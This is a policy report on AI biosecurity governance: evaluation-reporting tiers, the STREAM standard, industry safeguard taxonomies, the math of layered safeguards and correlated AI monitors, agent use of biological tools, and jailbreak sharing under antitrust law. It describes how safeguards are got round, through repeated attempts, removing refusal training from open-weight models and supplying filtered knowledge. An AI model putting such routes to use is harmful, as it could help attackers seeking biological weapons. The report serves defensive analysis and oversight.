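| Research question: can the model fix laboratory problems as well as a virologist? | Public | The company can omit details that reveal a hazardous threat |
| Field: virology | Public | After worrying results, the company can say only "biology" |
| General method: an automated test with 200 private questions | Public | Nothing |
| Methods and score for the public benchmark | Public, in full | Nothing |
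| The virologists' training and experience | Public | After worrying results, the company can give less detail |
| Name of the model | Public | The company withholds it if the results would help attackers |
| One example question, with the virus's name removed | Public | Trusted networks or private, if it is still hazardous |
| How the company calculated the scores | Public | Trusted networks, if the details point to abilities useful for misuse |
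| The scores of 62 and 40 percent, and the overall risk level | Public | The company withholds findings that confirm a new threat or an exploitable weakness |
| Limitations of the test | Public | Nothing |
| The complete attack scenario behind the questions | Trusted networks | Private, if the potential harm is very great |
| Detailed interpretation of the scores | Trusted networks | The company can publish some of it in general terms |
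| Prompts, tools and fine-tuning that raised the score | Trusted networks | The company can publish the hours spent or the general approach |
| The way around the safeguards | Private | Wider sharing after a fix, or after a set period such as 12 months |
| The 200 questions | Private | Trusted networks, in some cases |
| Data used to fine-tune the model for the test | Private | Nothing, though the company can announce that it left certain data out of training |

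The guidelines on naming a model can conflict. The Forum advises evaluators to name a model that is already public, because outside experts can then help reduce the danger. It also advises them not to name a model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. If a public model had such a weakness, the company could justify either naming it or withholding the name.

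### Two disputes over openness

Many of the experts whom the Forum consulted wanted companies to publish their elicitation techniques, but there was too little consensus to put the techniques in Tier 1. A score means little without them, because the same model can perform very differently depending on its prompts, its tools and how many attempts it gets. A poor result may only show that the evaluators did not try very hard. But publishing the techniques may help an attacker get the best biological performance from a model, and a company may also regard them as trade secrets.

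As a compromise, the Forum suggests that a company might publish how many hours it spent or name a general approach, such as giving the model tools. This is better than nothing, but 300 hours of poor prompting could reveal less about a model than ten hours of good prompting, and outsiders couldn't tell which the company had done.

The other dispute concerns what the Forum calls an *inability safety claim*, a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A company may use such a claim in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Suppose the model in the example had scored 25 percent instead of 62, and the company concluded that the model could not help a novice. Some experts argue that such a claim calls for more openness in every category. If the model really lacks the ability, a detailed report gives an attacker little to exploit. Outsiders also need the details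 to check the claim, because a mistake could lead the company to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

One objection to publishing test details is that they might help an attacker find a capability the company wrongly concluded its model lacked. This concern is strongest for the hazardous questions, which the company could still keep private. It is a weaker reason to hide the number of questions or how the company graded the answers. The case for openness is particularly strong for elicitation methods, because a claim that a model lacks a capability depends on how hard the evaluators tried to draw it out.

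When a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. This is reasonable for any single report, but more models will cross thresholds as they improve, and the public could learn less about testing just as the models become more dangerous.

### An independent standard

STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) appeared in August 2025 and applies to the reports that companies publish about new models, often called system cards. It concentrates on what an outsider needs to judge a test, while the Forum's tiers are mainly about what is safe to publish.

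McCaslin and colleagues work at several organisations outside the Forum, including METR, SecureBio, Stanford University and GovAI, which researches AI governance. They are independent of the member firms, although companies use SecureBio's tests in their own reports. The three lead authors separately expanded an earlier checklist, merged their drafts, and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final version to score two model reports, which helped the authors find ambiguous wording.

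The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

- relevance to a threat, including what score would indicate danger and an example question (3 criteria)
- construction and grading of the test (9)
- elicitation, including the version of the model and the safeguards active during testing (3)
- the model's performance, including the statistical uncertainty (3)
- comparison with human experts or another baseline (5)
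- interpretation of the results (5)

Some criteria are alternatives, so no report has to meet all 28. For example, a report on a test with human graders does not need to meet the criteria for automatic graders. A reviewer gives one point for each criterion a report fully satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion that applies.

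This first version covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological risks, so it is narrower than the Forum's tiers, which also apply to red-teaming and controlled studies. It also measures only the quality of the reporting, so a company could get full marks for honestly describing a bad test.

### How three company reports scored

Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped to write STREAM, used it to grade reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They chose some of the most detailed reports available in spring 2025. For each test, they counted how many of the applicable criteria the report met at least partly.

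| Report | Published | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 of 20 for one test, 8 of 22 for another |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | At most 11 of 23 for any test |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 June 2025 | At most 5 of 19 for any test |

Google DeepMind was the only one of the three companies to publish confidence intervals for its virology results, but also the only one to leave out human experts' scores. For 16 of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues considered, at least one company's report met the criterion partly or fully. Each company could therefore improve its report a lot by including the kinds of information its competitors already publish.

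Gemini's results were hard to interpret without human scores. Google DeepMind's report showed that the model was somewhat better than earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, Gemini did better than the experts on three tests and about as well on the other three. The comparison favors Gemini on the virology test, where the experts took a harder version, but it still shows the model's ability much more clearly.

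None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. They omitted full details of elicitation, the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion, and example questions. Anthropic's report, for instance, included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether the questions required reasoning or only recall.

Information hazards do not easily explain why the reports lack example questions. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum recommended that every benchmark report include one, with any hazardous details removed. All three companies belong to the Forum and published their reports within about fifteen weeks of that recommendation. OpenAI had less than a month to follow it, but adding one redacted question takes little work.

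The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) is more favourable to Anthropic. It rates the company's biological and chemical reporting as highly detailed, with more than ten evaluations, and Google DeepMind's as moderately detailed. It found no such testing reported for R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The two assessments are compatible, because a report can describe many tests and still omit much of what a reader needs to judge each one.

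Reed and colleagues' grades involve some subjective judgement, although the graders sent their assessments to the companies and considered any disagreements. The grades cover only three reports, all from before STREAM existed, so they cannot show whether the standard has had any effect.

### Where STREAM asks for more than Tier 1

The two approaches call for many of the same things, including example questions, headline results and an overall conclusion about risk, but STREAM calls for more in several areas.

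| Subject | The Forum's Tier 1 | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Possibly the hours spent or the general approach | The techniques used; for full marks, also resource limits and a description of any fine-tuning data |
| Uncertainty | Concerns about statistical power, as a limitation | Confidence intervals or similar measures, and the number of test runs |
| Evidence that would change the conclusion | Not included | What results would have indicated a higher risk, and whether the company recorded this in advance |
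| Future performance | Not included | A forecast for the next 3 to 6 months, or 12 to 24 months for an open model |
| Time to consider the results | Not included | How long the safety team had before release |
| Disagreement among evaluators | Not included | Whether there was any, and how the company dealt with it |

Information hazards explain the first difference but not the last two. An attacker gains very little from learning that a safety team had three days to review its results, or that two of its members objected to the conclusion. These facts are more likely to embarrass a company than to help an attacker, and they would help the public judge whether the company took the tests seriously. A framework that sorts information by hazard gives companies no reason to withhold them, but the Forum does not ask companies to publish them.

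*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, also advises evaluators to document their metrics, datasets and protocols transparently. This guidance is about AI evaluations in general, though, and biology has more information that is dangerous to publish.

Under STREAM, a company can leave sensitive details out of its public report without losing marks if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes that party's statement about them. The Forum could add this to its own system quite easily, because Tier 2 already lets companies show detailed methods to governments and trusted researchers. The Forum does not currently ask those recipients to tell the public whether the testing was good.

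## Which safeguards do the companies share?

When a company's tests suggest that a model has crossed the non-expert uplift threshold, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) points out that member firms' safety frameworks describe these safeguards only in general terms, without specifying which techniques suit biological risk. It tries to fill that gap by describing 21 measures, with a biological use and the known weaknesses of each.

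The brief mainly covers large language models and catastrophic attacks. It does not cover how to protect the safeguards themselves from attack, or internal company measures such as safety culture.

### Five functions and three levels

The Forum classifies safeguards by how they reduce misuse and by the level at which they work. Model-level safeguards change the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. System-level safeguards filter or restrict what passes between the model and its users, without changing the model. Societal-level safeguards work outside AI, for example at companies that sell synthetic DNA.

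*Capability limitation* aims to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *data filtering*, developers remove hazardous documents from the training data. Several developers have had outside help with this. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that its lists of dangerous biological topics informed the design of several frontier models. Filtering is difficult mainly because so much of this knowledge is dual-use. A model may also reach dangerous conclusions by combining harmless material. *Targeted unlearning* aims to remove the knowledge after training without a full retraining, but the Forum warns that modest effort may reverse it.

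*Behavioural alignment* changes how a model responds without removing its knowledge. In *refusal training*, developers fine-tune the model on examples of requests it should decline, and reward it for the kinds of answer human reviewers prefer. The model's underlying abilities remain, so a jailbreak or further training can bring them out again.

SecureBio combines several biosecurity benchmarks into one index. Some newer models score lower on it than older models in the same family because their developers added refusals, which count against a model's score. Even so, scores are still rising overall.

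*Detection and intervention* covers what a company can do while people are using the model. Automated monitoring scans the user's requests and the model's answers, and can block either. A filter that checks one message at a time may miss a project spread over many messages or accounts, and it may block legitimate scientific questions. *Abuse monitoring* looks for suspicious patterns in a user's behaviour over a longer period. Such patterns are hard to define without invading users' privacy or flagging ordinary research.

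*Access control* determines who can use a model and which of its abilities they can reach. A company might release a new model to a small group of verified researchers first and widen access in stages, although monitoring gets harder as the group grows. It might also require users to prove their identity, but criminals can steal identities, and some legitimate users have good reasons to stay anonymous.

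The fifth function, *supporting ecosystem mitigations*, covers ways developers can help with defences that other people run. The best-known is synthesis screening, which could stop an attacker who already has a dangerous design from turning it into physical material. AI developers can help by telling DNA companies about new kinds of misuse and by building better screening software. But screening depends on a good database of dangerous sequences, and not every DNA seller screens (a later section covers the laws). Another example is oversight of automated laboratories that run experiments for remote customers. The Forum notes that regulation tends to lag behind this technology, and that attackers may look for an unregulated provider.

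Only some of these safeguards carry over to biological tools. According to the Frontier Model Forum, access control is widely used for these tools and data filtering is increasingly common, but behavioural alignment and detection exist only in theory. One obstacle is defining a dangerous output. A reviewer can recognise written advice about a weapon, but a biological tool may produce only a sequence or structure, which gives few clues about the user's purpose.

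### What all six frameworks mention

The brief uses three symbols to classify 17 technical measures, counting three forms of refusal training separately. The symbols mark measures that every member firm's framework explicitly mentions, those that only some do, and those that are experimental or proposed.

| Status in July 2025 | Technical measures |
|---|---|
| In every member's framework | Fine-tuning on examples of refusals; training on human preferences; automated monitoring of inputs and outputs |
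| In some frameworks | Data filtering; training on feedback from another AI model; specially trained classifiers; abuse monitoring; staged deployment; blocking users in sanctioned countries |
| In some frameworks, but experimental | Targeted unlearning |
| Experimental or proposed | Specialised models that lack dangerous knowledge; training on deliberately false information; training against jailbreaks; access that depends on the user's credentials; covertly slowing or degrading answers; identity checks; limits on a model's use of biological tools |

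Only three of the 17 measures appear in every framework. Two are standard ways to train a model to refuse, and the third is automated monitoring, so in effect the companies share two safeguards. The brief leaves the six societal measures unmarked, so readers cannot tell from it which ones any company has promised to support.

A mark for full agreement shows only that the companies' frameworks mention a technique. The companies may not use it in a current model, or use it well (a later section covers which safeguards they switched on, and when). The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Meta's framework gives examples of safeguards but does not prescribe a fixed set, so a technique can count as agreed partly because Meta listed it as something it might do.

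The companies might well have agreed on these two safeguards without the Forum. The same comparison found that xAI, which is not a member, also refers to safety training and to input and output filters in its framework. These are ordinary methods of preventing a chatbot from giving harmful answers of any kind, so a developer would have reason to use them even without concerns about biological weapons.

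Some of the table's marks are also inconsistent. The brief classes training against jailbreaks as experimental only, although one of its footnotes lists the technique as part of OpenAI's framework. It also classes identity checks as experimental, but describes access control in general as widely used. The table is best read as a rough count for July 2025. Anthropic and Google have since rewritten their frameworks, and the Frontier Model Forum's list of publications contains no revised taxonomy.

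### No recommended combination

The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to use several safeguards together but does not say which combination is best, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks. The right choice also depends on the model and how the company releases it. This is a fair account of the science, but it leaves the advice so broad that a company with two safeguards and a company with ten could both claim to follow it.

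Some outside researchers have been more willing to choose among safeguards. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* compares options by their projected feasibility and impact, and recommends developing seven strategies that contain 12 measures. One of the seven is model unlearning, which the Forum considers partly experimental and doubts is robust. Because projected impact is an estimate, the ranking does not settle which safeguards to choose, but it gives companies and governments specific proposals to debate.

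The Forum also leaves open whether a model should always refuse a dangerous request outright. A refusal may encourage an attacker to try methods that are harder to notice. A company could instead rely more on monitoring and intervene later, or covertly give slower or worse answers. With the covert approach, a legitimate scientist flagged by mistake would not know that the answers were unreliable.

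### How much each layer adds

The case for using several safeguards rests on multiplying their miss rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers but "nobody says what a layer is worth", and gives the basic formula. If three safeguards miss fractions m₁, m₂ and m₃ of all attacks, and they fail independently, the fraction that gets past all three is m₁ × m₂ × m₃. If each misses 10 percent, 0.1 percent of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

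This result depends on the safeguards failing independently. If all three miss the same attempts, 10 percent get through, and the second and third safeguards add nothing. A company that tests the safeguards one at a time cannot tell whether they fail independently, because each one's miss rate is the same either way.

Most real systems probably fall in between. Suppose that each of the three safeguards misses 10 percent of all attempts, that 2 percent of all attempts use a trick that defeats all three, and that the safeguards fail independently on the rest.

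| Safeguards | Successes in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| One | 1,000 |
| Three that fail independently | 10 |
| Three that fail together | 1,000 |
| Three that share the 2 percent weakness | About 205 |
| Four that share the 2 percent weakness | About 200 |
| Three that share it, plus one of a different kind that also misses 10 percent | About 21 |

When the three safeguards share a weakness, about 20 times as many attempts succeed as multiplying their individual failure rates would predict. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind barely helps, while adding one without that weakness blocks nine-tenths of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.

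Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often pairs of automated checks both missed dangerous actions by AI agents, such as deleting a database. Two AI checkers that each missed 10.5 percent of dangerous actions would together have missed 1.1 percent if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2 percent. An AI checker combined with a set of fixed rules missed 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected from independent errors. The tests did not involve biology or attackers who adapted to the checkers, so the figures don't show how a biological safeguard would perform against a determined attacker. They do suggest that two AI models may be poor backups for each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research showing that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so the problem may grow.

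The two safeguards that all six companies share could both miss the same dangerous request. The Frontier Model Forum's technical report *Frontier Mitigations* (June 2025) explains that the classifier monitoring a model can be another copy of that model. If the original does not recognise a request as dangerous, the copy may not either. The July brief calls for safeguards with "uncorrelated failure modes" but does not identify which of its 21 measures would fail independently of one another. The technical report describes testing safeguards individually and in combination, and only the combined tests would reveal a shared weakness.

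If a system lets through only 0.1 percent of attempts, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts still has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. One success may yield only a single useful answer, which is far less than someone needs to make a weapon, but an attacker can keep trying. The company has to notice the repeated attempts and close the account, which is the purpose of abuse monitoring. In July 2025, only some of the frameworks mentioned abuse monitoring.

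Adding safeguards also blocks more legitimate requests. If each of three safeguards wrongly blocks 2 percent of harmless requests, and these mistakes are independent, together they block 5.9 percent. Independence therefore makes the safeguards better at stopping attackers but also more disruptive to scientists.

### When AI agents use biological tools

The taxonomy listed AI agents' use of specialised biological tools as a subject for further work, and the Frontier Model Forum published its brief on the subject a year later, in July 2026. Many of these tools are hard to use because people need to know which tool suits a task, prepare the data, sometimes write code and interpret technical results. An agent can take over some of this work. Making existing tools easier to use may be enough to help a novice, even if the agent discovers no new biology.

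Experts can already run the tools, but the Forum is concerned that an agent that coordinates several tools and searches through many possible designs might help a skilled team create something more harmful than it could have created alone. The brief calls this raising the "ceiling of harm", and the non-expert uplift threshold does not capture it.

Agents may also undermine access control, the safeguard that tool developers use most. An agent might be able to reproduce some of a restricted tool's functions from published research and open software, or find a less restricted alternative. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards built into individual tools are ineffective against today's agents.

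The Forum recommends separate monitoring for agents, covering the tools they call, the code they run, the data they access and how these steps fit together, because monitoring designed for chat checks only requests and answers. Suppose a user asks an agent to redesign an enzyme, and the agent works for three hours and makes 200 calls to four programs. The request and the final summary might both look like ordinary drug research, and anything suspicious would be in the calls between them.

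Such a monitor is difficult to build. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges in a footnote that suitable data for training classifiers may be hard to find. A good training set would presumably need examples of dangerous tool use, and collecting them would create an information hazard. A company can also monitor only its own agents, not everyone who uses the tools.

For riskier work, the brief suggests restricting access, requiring extra authorisation, keeping logs and having people review what the agent does. A company could also let trusted users connect agents to biological tools before giving everyone else access. The brief does not specify how capable an agent must be before a company should adopt these measures.

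### Can agents choose the right tool?

The Forum's concern about novices is based partly on a June 2026 study from RAND, a US research organisation. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on seven AI models from February and April 2026. Four were closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer's service. The other three were *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download their parameters.

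The researchers wrote 61 questions. Thirty-two asked which tool would perform a particular function, such as generating protein structures, without mentioning any wider purpose. The other 29 described a biological design task that involved some risk. The agents answered every question twice, once by choosing from a list of 53 tools and once without the list. They could search the web.

Six of the seven models scored above 80 percent on the questions about function when they had the list, and all seven did slightly worse without it. Every model scored lower on the riskier scenarios, partly because refusals and content filters blocked many answers, which Lee and colleagues counted as failures. But models that answered nearly all the questions also did worse on the scenarios. The scenarios used different and possibly harder questions, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the added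 context.

Most of the blocked answers came from closed models, while open-weight models rarely refused. Refusals would probably make some of the closed models of little use to someone who openly described a dangerous project, but Lee and colleagues consider this a brittle defence.

The study did not include human novices, so it did not measure uplift. Choosing a tool is also only an early step. In two further case studies, agents could often operate a tool for a simple task, but not reliably. The researchers worked only on computers and did not check whether the resulting designs would work. The study still matters for the thresholds because, if not knowing which tool to use was once a barrier for novices, current models can largely remove it.

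### What the briefs leave open

The taxonomy listed three subjects for future work: more robust safeguards, standard methods for testing them, and how safeguards affect a model's performance. The Forum has not published a biology brief devoted to either of the last two. Without a common test, outsiders cannot tell a filter that misses 10 percent of dangerous requests from one that misses 30 percent, and nobody can repeat the layering calculation with real figures for the six companies.

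Open-weight models are a bigger gap. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer cannot see what they ask it, close their account or check their identity. Automated monitoring works only if the user chooses to run it. Refusal training remains in the downloaded copy, but the user can remove it with further training. Releasing a model's weights therefore weakens both safeguards that all six frameworks mention. The problem also exists within the Forum, since Meta, a member, released its Llama 4 models with open weights.

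Capability limitation holds up better, because a user cannot simply switch on knowledge that the model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering training data makes open-weight models harder to tamper with. Its experiments combined filtering with *circuit-breaking*, a training method that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful material. The combination resisted some kinds of attack better than filtering alone.

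The Frontier Model Forum warns that users can get around data filtering by supplying the missing knowledge themselves, in a prompt or through fine-tuning. This is probably easier for an expert, who knows what is missing, than for a novice. At least for open-weight models, data filtering may therefore be one of the more useful safeguards against misuse by non-experts, the threat that the companies agree on. However, only some of their frameworks mentioned it in July 2025.

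The two briefs offer little advice specific to open-weight models. The taxonomy notes that refusal training may be less robust for them, and the 2026 brief adds that users could modify them or connect them to outside tools. Neither brief gives a level of biological capability above which a company should not release a model's weights. A shared rule would matter most for this decision, because a company cannot take the weights back after releasing them.

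The Frontier Model Forum also expects the safeguards on closed models to lose some of their value over time. As training gets cheaper, other developers may build equally capable models without safeguards, and societal measures would then become more important. One such measure is synthesis screening, in which a DNA company can check an order regardless of which model the customer used. However, screening software must keep adapting as AI changes the sequences that people can design.

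Governments and scientists could also restrict access to the most dangerous biological data. Pharmaceutical companies already limit access to much of their data, so open-source tools and data are the greater worry, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Steph Guerra, who co-wrote the RAND study, told Axios that tiered access could let only legitimate scientists use the data most open to misuse. Such restrictions might slow research and would do little about data that people have already downloaded.

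## What do the companies tell one another, and under what rules?

A jailbreak that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's, so a company that finds one often has information its competitors need. On 28 March 2025, the Forum announced that all its member firms had signed an agreement to share such discoveries. Participation is voluntary and open only to members. The agreement covers serious risks to national security and public safety, including CBRN weapons and advanced cyber attacks.

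According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Frontier Model Forum worked with the companies' experts and lawyers for about a year to decide what the companies could share and to set up legal protections. The Forum also tried out sharing information through briefings on work that members were publishing anyway, such as several jailbreaks Anthropic had described and OpenAI's threat reports.

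### Three kinds of information

*Vulnerabilities* are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, or stop it from working as intended. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Vulnerabilities are probably the most useful category for biology, because other companies can immediately test their own models for the same flaws.

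*Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. The Forum's examples include information about possible attackers and their methods. The definition concerns attacks on models, so it is unclear how far it covers a person who wants a biological weapon. It would presumably cover someone who used a jailbreak to get dangerous answers, but might not cover someone who asked ordinary-looking questions for months until the company closed the account. Other companies would want to know about that person too.

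*Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons. A company might warn the others that its new model is unexpectedly good at fixing failed virology experiments. Such a warning is more commercially sensitive than a report of a jailbreak, because competitors learn from it how good an unreleased product is.

### Nine permitted uses

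Companies may use the information they receive only for certain purposes. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief the Frontier Model Forum published in May 2026, lists nine. The invented examples below show how each use might apply to a jailbreak that exposes biological content.

| Permitted use | What a recipient might do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Learn the signs that someone is trying the jailbreak |
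| Safe development of models | Create artificial training examples that teach its model to refuse |
| Incident response | Plan in advance who will act if the jailbreak spreads |
| Model evaluations | Add the jailbreak to its red-team exercises |
| Safeguards | Strengthen its filters against the method |
| Safety research | Study why the method works |
| Safety guidance | Change its internal policies |
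| Monitoring and detection systems | Look for unusual behaviour across many conversations |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check whether its own systems have the same weakness |

None of the Forum's descriptions mentions passing the information on to a government, a DNA company or an AI developer outside the Forum. The agreement itself may allow this, but the Forum has not published it.

The restrictions mainly protect the company that shares information. A record of a successful jailbreak contains a strong model's answers, and a competitor could in principle train on many such answers to copy the model's abilities. The agreement lets recipients create training data only to fix known safety gaps. But the Forum describes no check on what recipients do, and an engineer who has read about a rival's unreleased model will still know about it when planning the next product.

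### Why competition law matters

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts usually apply it in one of two ways. They treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harms.

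Even an exchange of information can reduce competition, because companies that know one another's plans have less reason to hurry. Suppose one company tells the other five that it will delay a model by three months to improve its biological safeguards. The others now know they can also take three months without falling behind. This may be good for safety, but customers have to wait longer for a better product. If all six companies had agreed on the delay, a court might treat it as an agreement to restrict output. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause may be the most useful safety measure available and is also one of the hardest to defend under antitrust law.

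Sharing a jailbreak carries much less legal risk. In 2014, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, which enforce US competition law, said that properly designed sharing of technical cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* contrasts such information with prices, output, customers, costs and strategic plans. It adds that the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate on their models' capabilities or release dates. By that reasoning, sharing information under the vulnerabilities category of the Forum's agreement carries less legal risk than sharing it under the capabilities category.

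Companies also have less legal protection when they share biological information than when they share cyber information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the law already covers relevant research by AI companies, but recommends an explicit exemption because that coverage is uncertain. A jailbreak is arguably a flaw in a computer system, whatever information it exposes, but a warning about a model's virology capabilities is harder to describe as cybersecurity.

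Another law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. Courts must judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason, and companies that lose may have to pay only actual damages rather than triple damages. But the law expressly excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not protect a coordinated pause.

The two agencies also had general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, but withdrew them in December 2024, shortly before the Forum's members signed their agreement. In February 2026 they asked for public comments to help write new ones, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Regulators Plan Guide for When Business Rivals Can Share Data* (2026). *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) records that Anthropic had called for guidance specifically on safety cooperation.

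Antitrust officials have been less worried than the companies that working together on safety could break the law. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, according to Mondaq. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any AI company with a concern. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said in September 2026 that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an antitrust exemption, because he thought the companies wanted to keep out new competitors. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the same day that his company needed no waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

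These statements suggest that competition law is a weak reason for a company to withhold a jailbreak from its rivals, but a better reason to be careful about release dates. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) still raised the question of whether companies that coordinate or slow their releases for safety need special protection.

In Congress, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about biological threats, cyber threats, loss of control over AI systems and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* relays a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed source, that the proposal had become part of an annual defence bill. If the proposal passes, warnings about biological threats will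 have explicit protection similar to what cyber warnings already have.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response each need their own rules. People often use the three terms interchangeably.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, usually before any harm | After an event that meets a set definition, by a deadline | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
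| Who is involved | Companies, researchers and governments, in any direction | Usually a company notifying an authority | The affected company, with outside help if needed |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the problem and repairing the damage |
| Obligation | Voluntary | Usually a legal duty | Depends on the incident |
| Invented example | A company warns rivals about a new jailbreak | A company notifies a regulator that someone used the jailbreak to get dangerous biological help | The company blocks the method and closes the accounts involved |

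The Forum handles only the first of these. Two days after publishing the brief, it presented slides with the same title at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, and said in them that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

The Forum advises governments to define reportable incidents narrowly and leave near misses and early warning signs to voluntary sharing. It also recommends that taking part in a sharing scheme should not by itself trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less. This is a reasonable concern, and a regulator that received hundreds of trivial reports might overlook a serious one. But under such a system, a company could warn five competitors about a biological near miss without any public authority finding out (a later section covers the legal duties to report).

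### How a warning might travel

Suppose a company's testers find a jailbreak that makes its model answer biological questions it should refuse. The jailbreak also works on three of the other five members' models, but the company does not know this yet.

The company may warn all five through the Forum's private channel. The Forum intends shared information to reach the teams that build technical solutions to the risk, so the warning should go to safety engineers, not sales staff. Recipients may use it to test their models, train them to refuse and adjust their monitoring, but not to advertise their models as safer, because none of the nine permitted uses covers marketing.

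A company can also approach the government on its own. Meserole (2026) notes in his written testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape*, that many developers already have voluntary channels with US agencies, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

As far as the Forum's public descriptions show, a company that finds a flaw need not tell the others, and those that receive a warning need not test for it, fix anything or report back. Suppose four companies' models share a flaw. If the company that finds it keeps quiet and repairs only its own model, three vulnerable models remain. If it warns the others and two of them act, one vulnerable model remains, which is enough for an attacker. The unpublished agreement may contain firmer duties, especially on confidentiality, but the Forum consistently calls it voluntary.

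A company that shares information accepts the liability risk described earlier and reveals a weakness in its product to competitors, while the benefit goes mainly to those competitors and the public. It may still share because it expects useful warnings in return. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses value if participants fear legal or commercial harm. It does not mention any minimum contribution, so a member could receive the others' warnings for years without providing any.

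Developers outside the Forum would not receive information through this channel. Neither would companies that build biological tools, even though an AI agent might use a jailbroken model together with those tools.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that outside researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies, although the companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. The Forum's six members can share only what they know, so its channel does not help when a researcher's discovery reaches none of them.

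### A conflict with the reporting tiers

The Forum's reporting tiers seem to discourage this kind of warning, because they keep specific vulnerabilities private until the developer has fixed them or a set period has passed. The Forum published the tiers ten days before it announced the sharing agreement.

In the invented case, a company that followed the tiers strictly might spend two months fixing its model before it told anyone, while the three other vulnerable models remained open to attack. The agreement would let it warn the other companies on the first day, when a warning is most useful but a leak would also do the most damage.

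The two documents can be reconciled. The tiers are for people who write up evaluations, while the agreement creates a confidential channel with its own restrictions. The private tier is for people responsible for guarding against a model's risks, who could reasonably include engineers at another company whose model has the same flaw. But the Forum has not explained how the two documents relate in its public accounts of the agreement, so a cautious lawyer could cite the tiers as a reason to wait.

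### The first year

In its February 2026 *Progress Update* on the agreement's first year, the Forum said that member firms had successfully shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said this had "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer. By May, the Forum was making the stronger claim that the sharing had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not give an example in either document.

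The agreement's most specific result for biology was guidance on how models should answer dual-use prompts, along with data for testing the models. The Forum developed these resources for both biological and cyber risks, and planned to share more about them later in 2026.

SecureBio has built a set of biological prompts that includes 149 on dual-use research and 144 on harmless biology, some of it close to dangerous subjects. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* says a model should refuse the dual-use prompts from the general public but answer them for verified researchers, and should answer the harmless prompts for everyone. Testing with both kinds lets a company tell whether its safeguards are too weak or too strict. If it tested only with dangerous prompts, a model that refused to discuss biology at all could get a perfect score.

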